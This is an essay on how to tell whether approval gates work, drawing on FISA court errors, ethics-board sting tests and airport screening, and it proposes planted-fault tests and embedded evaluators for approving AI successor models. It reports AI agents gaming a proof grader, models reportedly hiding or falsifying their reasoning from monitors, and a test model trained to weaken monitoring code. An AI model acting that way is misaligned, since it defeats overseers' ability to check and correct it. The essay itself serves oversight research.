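This defends the surveillance court only if the other judges are doing their job, and Clarke concedes that they might all be rubber stamps. Two of his less prominent figures are better evidence for his theory. Connecticut judges approved 90% of requests for emergency restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the US patent office agreed to 92% of requests to re-examine a patent. Many people who ask for a restraining order have never done it before and can't know what a judge will accept. If near-perfect approval rates come from applicants knowing the standard, these applicants should fail more often, and they do. But the legal tests also differ, so inexperience may explain only some of the gap.

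### What the judges could not see

In August 2016, FBI investigators wanted to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. FBI lawyers thought it was a "close call" whether they had enough evidence, and the FBI did not apply. In September it received reports about Page from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and decided to apply. The court approved the first application in October and three renewals in 2017.

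Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, later reviewed more than a million documents to check the applications' accuracy. *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019) describes seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last renewal. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI serious reasons to doubt Steele's reports. The investigators did not tell the department's lawyers, so all three renewals left this out.

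Horowitz found no evidence that the agents had deliberately misled anyone, but he considered their explanations unsatisfactory. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Horowitz did not speculate about whether a judge who knew everything would have refused.

The case fits Clarke's theory up to a point. In August, the FBI held back an application that it might have lost. By September it had information that would satisfy a judge, though much of it was unreliable. This kind of selection removes applications that would look weak to a judge. It doesn't remove applications that look strong because someone left out awkward facts, and a careful judge may approve those as readily as a lazy one.

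After reviewing Page's case, Horowitz checked whether other applications had similar problems. Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. The FBI introduced these files after the court complained about errors in 75 applications. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, examined 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that the documents contradicted or failed to support, with an average of about 20 problems each.

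A statement without support in its file can still be true, and the FBI may have had the proof elsewhere. The Justice Department's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* replied that all 29 applications had shown probable cause and that the department had found only two material errors, neither of which invalidated an order. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the department eventually reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material. The FBI later found support outside the files for another 209 statements. The audit also found at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications.

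These figures are less alarming than an average of 20 problems per application. But the department was judging the seriousness of its own mistakes, and the auditors had checked only whether the files supported what the FBI had written, not whether it had left out facts. Omissions had done most of the harm in the Page case.

The approval rate and the audits therefore measure different things. The court is probably fairly strict about what it can read in an application, given how often it changes an order or makes the government change an application. But it has little power to check whether the facts in the application are accurate, because it relies on the government's word for them.

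### What the reforms changed

In December 2019, the FISA court ordered the government to submit a sworn account of how it would make each application accurate and complete (quoted in U.S. government, 2020). Agents now have to attest that they have disclosed everything that might cast doubt on their case. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Justice Department also planned 50% more oversight positions and unannounced visits to field offices. Reviewers had previously told each office in advance which application they would check, which gave staff time to look for missing documents.

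If these changes worked, the result is more likely to show in the number of proposals than in the approval rate. The court refused 5.7% of proposals in whole or part from 2017 to 2019, and 5.4% from 2021 to 2023, after most of the reforms had begun. Between those periods, the number of proposals fell by two-thirds, from 3,377 to 1,112. The FBI may have dropped weak applications that it would once have filed. It may also have dropped good ones to avoid the extra paperwork, or had fewer people to watch, and the pandemic may have contributed. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

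Other reforms let someone argue against the government. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside lawyer when an application raises a new or important legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. It made seven appointments in 2024, although some may have been in the same case. In January 2025, after hearing from one of these lawyers, the court refused an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agents were using the places it wanted to monitor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the opinion. A single refusal is only weak evidence that hearing from an outside lawyer makes the court more likely to refuse.

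In 2024, Congress extended the requirement to the court's reviews of Section 702, a large surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad. The programme does not need a court order for each target. The law authorising it expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

### Warrants, ethics committees and boards

Other bodies approve nearly as much, and for some of them there is a second measurement that makes the rate easier to interpret.

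In a 2025 Harvard Law Review study, Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley examined more than 33,000 reviews of ordinary search warrant applications in Utah, where police apply electronically and the system records when a judge opens and approves each application. Judges approved about 93% of the applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

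An adult reads perhaps 250 words a minute, so a judge can read about 750 words in three minutes. That may be enough for a routine request to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, but not for a long statement about a suspect's movements over several weeks. Review times are useful because they limit how much a reviewer could have read, however well the applicants chose what to file. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer was careful, since someone may open a document and then do something else.

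How often a research ethics committee asks for changes is a better measure of its influence than its approval rate. The committees that review medical research in Britain's National Health Service reject fewer than one application in ten at the first review. Most of the rest get a provisional answer, and the researchers must reply to questions or make changes before the committee will approve the study. These requests influence how people conduct research, but many concern the wording of leaflets for patients, and a committee could correct many leaflets and still miss a dangerous dose. Undercover tests with fictitious studies measure more directly whether committees catch such dangers.

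In Britain, a minister decides whether to issue a surveillance warrant, and a senior judge called a judicial commissioner must approve it before anyone can use it, except in an emergency. The commissioners refuse far fewer than one application in a hundred. This could easily be because officials and a minister have already weeded out the weak applications. But in 2019, MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioners that it had been breaking the rules for storing intercepted data. The commissioners had relied on MI5's earlier assurances when they approved warrants. Adrian Fulford, the judge in charge of the commissioners, concluded that those assurances could not be reconciled with what MI5 had known for a long time. As in the Page case, the judges learned of the problem only because someone with access to the applicant's own records revealed it.

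Company boards are more like the people who approve AI models, since they work with the executives whose proposals they judge. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of issues. They asked for more information or an update on 8% and took some initiative on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings.

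The 63% figure makes boards look more active than they were, because each meeting covers several issues. Boards took one of the three kinds of action on less than a fifth of issues, even if the three never overlapped. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that in 99% of cases, management gave the board only one option. A director who asks sharp questions about that proposal may improve it, but the executives have already decided which alternatives the board won't discuss. State-owned companies may differ from others, though, and some directors probably speak up outside meetings.

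### Permission requests from coding agents

The closest figure for AI comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests.

Claude Code's 93% approval rate is lower than the surveillance court's old rate, but it is even weaker evidence about safety. Most of the requests come from work the user has just asked for, so most deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who approved every dangerous request and users who caught every one would differ in overall approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The 93% rate is compatible with users who let through more than half of the dangerous requests, as people with a conventional prompt did in the experiment described earlier, and with users who let through far fewer.

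Anthropic treats the 93% approval rate as a sign of fatigue, and has built an automatic filter that can approve routine actions and block risky ones. It tested the filter on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the filter missed about 17% of them. This miss rate is a better kind of evidence than the approval rate because it measures what happens to requests already known to be bad, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for users.

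People who approve everything may still be paying attention. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. This works for a programmer who can see a mistake and undo it, but it would be a poor way to supervise a successor whose mistakes nobody recognises until later.

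### What carries over to AI successors

An approval rate for successors would be even less informative than the surveillance court's rate for wiretaps, because there would be only a few decisions to count, whereas the court has made thousands. Suppose a company's reviewers approve ten models in a row. If they had a 26% chance of refusing each one, they would still approve all ten about one time in 20. Ten straight approvals are therefore compatible with reviewers who refuse a quarter of the models they see, and also with reviewers who never refuse any.

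Where the count begins would matter just as much. A record of formal submissions might have left out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after internal tests, just as the old court figures left out proposals that the government dropped. Companies that want credit for a strict approval process should also report abandoned models and substantial changes, and say what the changes were, to answer Vladeck's complaint.

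The selection effect will probably be strong at an AI company. The people who build a successor work in the same buildings as the people who approve it, know what reviewers asked for last time, and can get an informal opinion before they submit it. This can make successors safer, as the court's hints probably make applications better, but it can also teach the builders what reviewers notice.

The main difference between the cases is what the applicant knows. The FBI had the facts about Carter Page in its own records, so an inspector with enough time and access could find them. Requiring agents to disclose contrary evidence is a sensible remedy when someone has that evidence. But if AI systems did most of the work on a successor and one of them introduced a fault that no employee noticed, every employee could truthfully sign a statement that they had disclosed all the contrary evidence they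 knew of, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in the company's files. Inspecting the files would still catch a company that concealed what it knew or claimed to have run tests it had skipped.

Unlike most approvals of AI models, FISA orders expire. Every 90 days, the FBI has to persuade a judge again that surveillance of an American target is justified, and it is supposed to check all its old statements as well as the new ones. Some agents told the inspector general that they checked only what they had added. In one case, errors from the first application reappeared in every renewal. The safety argument for a new model could go wrong in the same way if its writers copy claims from the last model's argument and check only the new paragraphs. Each copied claim would by then have passed several approvals and would look more reliable as a result, although nobody had tested it on the new model.

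## Signs that approval of AI successors has become empty

A company approves only a few successors a year, so an observer needs years to tell whether its reviewers have any effect. Reviewers who refuse one successor in ten on average will still approve ten in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an observer starts out thinking that the reviewers are equally likely to refuse at this rate or to approve everything, then after ten straight approvals the observer should still think there is a 26% chance that they refuse one in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal at this rate, the observer would have to watch 29 decisions, which takes about seven years at four successors a year. By then, the reviewers and the models would have changed so much that the early decisions would hardly matter.

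A refusal wouldn't prove that the reviewers' approval means anything, because reviewers who decide at random also refuse sometimes. Outsiders can learn more, and sooner, by looking at how the reviewers work and by submitting something faulty to see whether they notice.

### Seven signs and their innocent causes

| What to measure | Worrying result | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each reviewer spent on the evidence, compared with its length | Nobody had time to read it | The reviewers had followed the work for months or divided up the reading |
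| Conditions attached to approvals | None, or only changes of wording | The builder fixed the problems before submitting |
| Specific evidence cited in the written reasons | The same text would fit any successor | The company kept sensitive details out of the document |
| Reviewers' recorded predictions, compared with events | They do no better than last year's figures would | The successor behaves much like the previous model |
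| What a refusal would cost the reviewers and the company | Refusing would end a career or a promised launch | The reviewers would refuse anyway |
| Share of the tests that someone other than the builder chose | The builder chose them all | The builder followed a standard list |
| Time and work needed to go back to the previous model | The company already depends on the successor | Testers had to use it in order to test it |

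As with the Utah judges' search warrants, the time spent on a review limits how much the reviewer can have read. At 400 words a page, Anthropic's August risk report takes about five hours to read once, so someone who approved it after 40 minutes could have read only about 25 pages. In 1996, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that some medical ethics boards spent only a minute or two on each review (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

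A condition of approval is good evidence of influence if it changes the successor or what people may do with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Two weeks later, the company announced a broad release but at first limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The review changed who could use the model and how, even though the model passed.

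To check whether a reviewer's written reasons are specific, someone could remove the models' names from ten decisions and ask an engineer to match each decision to its model. Guessing would get one right on average. But an AI system can now write reasons that accurately cite evidence the reviewer never opened, so asking the reviewer about that evidence in person would also help.

If reviewers record 20 predictions about each of four successors in a year, outsiders can check 80 results instead of four decisions. Suppose the previous model took 30 unauthorised actions in its first three months. Reviewers who have studied the new model's tests predict that it will take 12, and it takes 14. This suggests that they learned something from the tests, because someone who knew only the old figure would have guessed 30. One accurate prediction could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a year of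 them.

Even reviewers who read every page can be misled if the builder chooses what they see. A builder could run 60 tests and report only the 40 that went well, and careful reviewers would approve the successor based on those 40. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for an automatic log of every test the builder started and checking a random sample of the unreported ones.

A company has more to lose by rejecting a successor when it has promised investors growth. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. Financial pressure doesn't prove that reviewers gave in, and OpenAI had slowed Astra only weeks earlier. A more direct test is whether the last few people who objected to a successor kept their jobs and their say in later decisions.

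Reversibility can disappear before anyone considers a public release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic staff were already using heavily in August for coding, AI agent work and data generation. If Anthropic later decided "Model 2" was unsafe, it could switch the model off, but code and data the model had produced might already be part of its successors. Staff could test reversibility by going back to the previous model for a day and recording what stops working. They should also try to trace everything the newer model produced.

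The signs are more convincing when several appear together and when they worsen over time. If reports double in length over a year while review time halves and reviewers stop attaching conditions, innocent explanations become harder to believe. But all of these measures become less useful once reviewers know about them, because a reviewer can leave a document open overnight or add an easy condition to every approval.

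### Objections from staff and from AI systems

People who work on a successor may know things that the reviewers don't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, some of whom said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Employees who understood the implications feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

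This is not yet evidence that approval is empty. The companies had not released the models in question, so the gate for public release may have been working. People who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, and may not know about every safeguard. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually see more of the evidence, so his remark makes it slightly less likely that the concern comes from not knowing about safeguards, though it is only one person's impression.

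The doubts matter more for internal use. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, in which case approval for public release would matter little. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company could learn more than a reporter by anonymously surveying everyone who worked on a successor, before each decision, about whether they would approve it for internal use. If 60% would refuse, the reviewers may still have good reasons to approve it, but they should have to state them.

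AI systems may raise objections too, but these are useful only if someone reads them in time. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 AI agents worked on 71 problems at a simulated mathematics conference. The agents were instructed not to cheat. After 57 minutes, they had solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered how to make the automatic grader accept proofs that proved nothing, and others found the trick in a shared library of successful submissions. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems, some of which were open conjectures.

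About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm, while 62% never noticed. Some filed formal complaints, and one said it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. The agents could report problems through a private channel, but nobody was actively monitoring it. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) adds that people read the complaints only after it was over.

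The organisers were running an isolated experiment, so letting it continue was not reckless. At a real gate, the same arrangement would be a bad sign. Someone who checked the channel once an hour would probably have missed those 27 minutes. Questioning ten agents at random would have reached at least one of the objectors about 94% of the time, but only if somebody had done it within the half hour.

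Companies should therefore measure how long an objection takes to reach a person who can stop the work, and compare that with how quickly the work could do harm. They can measure this by sending a test objection through the channel and timing the response.

### What a fake medical device revealed

The same idea applies to whole reviews. In a *seeded-fault test*, someone submits work with a planted defect to see whether the reviewers catch it. GAO did this to American medical ethics boards, which must approve many studies on people before they begin. Its investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of a "significant risk". The investigators sent a deliberately vague plan for human trials to three private boards.

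One board approved the plan unanimously and called the device "probably very safe" in its minutes. Kutz reports that the board accepted a false claim that the government had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of a public database would have cast doubt on that claim. The board also never saw results from the animal tests that the plan mentioned. Its only condition was that the consent form be understandable at a fifth-grade reading level, yet anyone counting conditions would have credited the board with some influence.

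The other two boards asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal test results. A member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career. Reviewers can be good at catching one kind of fault but miss another, so a single detection rate can mislead.

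The first board's record showed no obvious sign of a problem. It had approved trials for major drug companies, and a government website listed it in connection with more than 70 research organisations. ProPublica identifies the board as Coast IRB, of Colorado, and quotes its admission that it had relied on its members' professional credentials.

GAO chose three boards with light paperwork requirements, so they were not a representative sample. Even in a representative sample, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test proved that a respectable board could approve a dangerous study without proper scrutiny, but it can't be used to estimate how many boards would do so.

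GAO also created a fake ethics board with only a mailbox for an office, and advertised it with the promise "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board plans for a trial involving invasive surgery. The US Department of Health and Human Services listed the board in its directory. The fake device company named the board as its ethics reviewer when it applied to be eligible for federal research funding, and the department approved the application. Three department employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day. Officials told Kutz that this approval did not meaningfully protect against manipulation. But one of the boards that had refused the fake study said that the company's approval number had made the company look credible.

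### False guns in real luggage

Airports routinely run seeded-fault tests, because a security screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Software adds a fake gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fake. If not, it records a miss and tells the screener.

The false threats also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images of objects for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reviewers who have approved many sound successors may also stop looking carefully because they rarely find faults, and planted faults would give them something to find.

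But a projected image tests only the person watching the screen. Carrying a physical object through a checkpoint also tests the scanners, the searches and the supervision. In 2015, according to press reports, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

### Designing the test for successors

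A seeded-fault test of a successor's gate can plant the fault in the safety argument or in the model. A false argument tests whether reviewers read and think. Someone outside the review team could alter the document so that it:

- reports a test of an earlier version as though it were a test of the successor
- treats no bad actions in 5,000 tasks as proof that none will happen in a million
- counts a missing survey answer as a favourable one
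- relies on two supposedly independent safeguards that share the same password.

If a company planted five such flaws in the documents for each of four successors in a year, it would have 20 results without having to make up a fictional successor. The person who planted the flaws would keep a sealed list of them. Once the reviewers had recorded a provisional decision, that person would reveal the flaws, restore the original documents and let the reviewers decide again, so that no real successor would pass or fail because of a planted flaw.

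Submitting a doctored model would test more of the process. Engineers could train a copy of an approved model to pursue a hidden goal, such as weakening the monitoring code whenever it worked on a later model. They would keep the copy on isolated computers and submit it as the next successor. The usual testers and reviewers would examine it and decide whether to approve it, without knowing what it was. If they approved it, the person with the sealed list would step in before anyone could use it. Auditing games use similar models to test audit methods, but this exercise would test whether a finding reaches the people who sign and changes their decision.

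The hardest part is keeping the test secret, because people at an AI company know when a large training run has finished and would suspect a model that appeared without one. The engineers could occasionally submit a doctored copy of the real successor before submitting the real one. That would delay the real successor by one review, and with so few successors, the company might manage only one or two such tests a year. It could test reviewers with flawed arguments more often.

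If reviewers catch none of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate is probably below about 14%, because reviewers with a 14% rate would miss all 20 only 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ = 0.049). If they catch 10, the true rate is probably between 27% and 73%. If they catch all 20, the true rate is probably above 86%. These ranges assume independent results, but five faults in one document are not quite independent, since a reviewer who has a bad week may miss them all.

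A company could require its reviewers to catch at least 10 of the 20 planted faults. Reviewers who catch 70% of faults on average would fail that test about 2% of the time, and reviewers who catch 30% on average would pass it about 5% of the time. The company also has to count false alarms, because reviewers who object to everything will catch every planted fault.

### Why planted faults may be too easy

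Planted faults cannot include the most worrying kind in a superhuman successor, the kind that no person would think of. A hidden goal that engineers train into a model over a few days may also leave clearer traces than one that develops during months of ordinary training. Reviewers who catch 18 of 20 planted faults may therefore catch a much smaller share of real ones.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because reviewers who miss faults that their colleagues could invent and describe will probably miss stranger ones too. The exception is a fault designed to defeat the reviewers' particular methods, which could be harder to find than any likely to arise by accident. A good test therefore includes easy, moderate and very hard faults, with separate results for each level.

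Airport software has a limited stock of images, and experienced screeners can learn to recognise them. Reviewers could also learn the habits of the people who plant flaws, so those people should change regularly. A company shouldn't let the same AI system write the flaws and help the reviewers look for them.

Companies can also use real faults to estimate how many remain unfound. Suppose two teams examine the same successor separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. Its 10 faults would then imply a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four would remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total if both teams tend to miss the same faults, so it cannot rule out a fault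 that no human would notice.

If reviewers catch none of the faults planted to test them, their approval is not evidence that the successor is safe, though their review may still delay it or make its builder more careful.

### Who should watch the gate

Reviewers can't plant the faults they are supposed to find, and a builder that wants quick approval would plant easy ones. The obvious people to plant the faults are *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026. He wants the evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

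Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information. These terms are better than those for METR's lighter review of the August risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

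The first results came from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. The terms allowed METR to share its main conclusions freely and to say whether they depended on the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

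Evidence about the approval process should be easier to publish. Knowing how many hours reviewers spent reading, or how many planted flaws they caught, would not help a rival train a better model, so Anthropic's reason for its redactions wouldn't apply.

They would also partly answer an objection in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that people talk about auditing AI companies before there is much to audit, because the companies make few safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Outside auditors might have to rely on judgment that nobody else can check. A claim that reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted flaws is narrow, but outsiders can check it and repeat the test next year.

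SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. It has too few staff, and it discloses that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Most importantly, METR has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

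The objection about authority is correct, and nothing in Anthropic's published terms resolves it. The objection about independence is serious, but METR's published work is evidence that it doesn't only repeat what the company wants to hear. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed a threshold that the company believed they had not. In May, METR also published an updated version of its review of an earlier report, in anticipation of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR therefore has some influence over documents, but that is much less than power over a successor.

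GAO didn't need the ethics boards' permission to test them. Evaluators of AI companies would need a similar legal right to plant faults without warning and publish the results. Amodei now includes embedded evaluators in his proposed principles for legislation, so a law could also give them this right. Someone should test the evaluators too. A second organisation could give them a flawed account of a gate and see whether they notice.

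Tests also have to be frequent enough to matter. GAO later found that the health department oversaw about 2,300 ethics boards but inspected few of them. One of its agencies aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, so visiting every board would take it more than 500 years.

### What should follow a failed test

Before a company tests its reviewers, it should decide what will follow a failure and tell the evaluators. Once it has learned that its reviewers miss most faults, it will find reasons to carry on, particularly if a valuable successor is waiting. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work in companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate their concerns. It lists three options for escalation, which are a senior employee responsible for safety,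 an independent body such as the board, and the government. If the senior employee is one of the reviewers who failed, the evaluators should go straight to the board, and to the government if the board does nothing.

The company should then stop treating the reviewers' approvals as evidence of safety. It should also re-examine every successor they have approved since they last passed a test, and any later model that those successors helped to build, just as a medical laboratory that discovers a faulty machine has to reconsider the results since the machine last worked properly. This may mean re-examining four successors if the company tests its reviewers once a year, or all of them if it has never tested its reviewers.

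Closing a failed review body may only move the problem elsewhere. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced within weeks that it would shut down once other boards had taken over its studies. That removed one bad board, but most of the others had never been tested. If an AI company closes a failed review body, it must also hold back successors, because it would gain from the failure if they could pass without review.

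Before replacing reviewers who missed faults, the company should ask the best specialists it can find to look for those faults, with as much time as they want. If the specialists find them, the reviewers were careless, rushed or badly chosen, and better ones might catch such faults. If the specialists miss them too, new reviewers won't help, and the company shouldn't ask anyone to certify a successor as safe until people have better ways to examine it.
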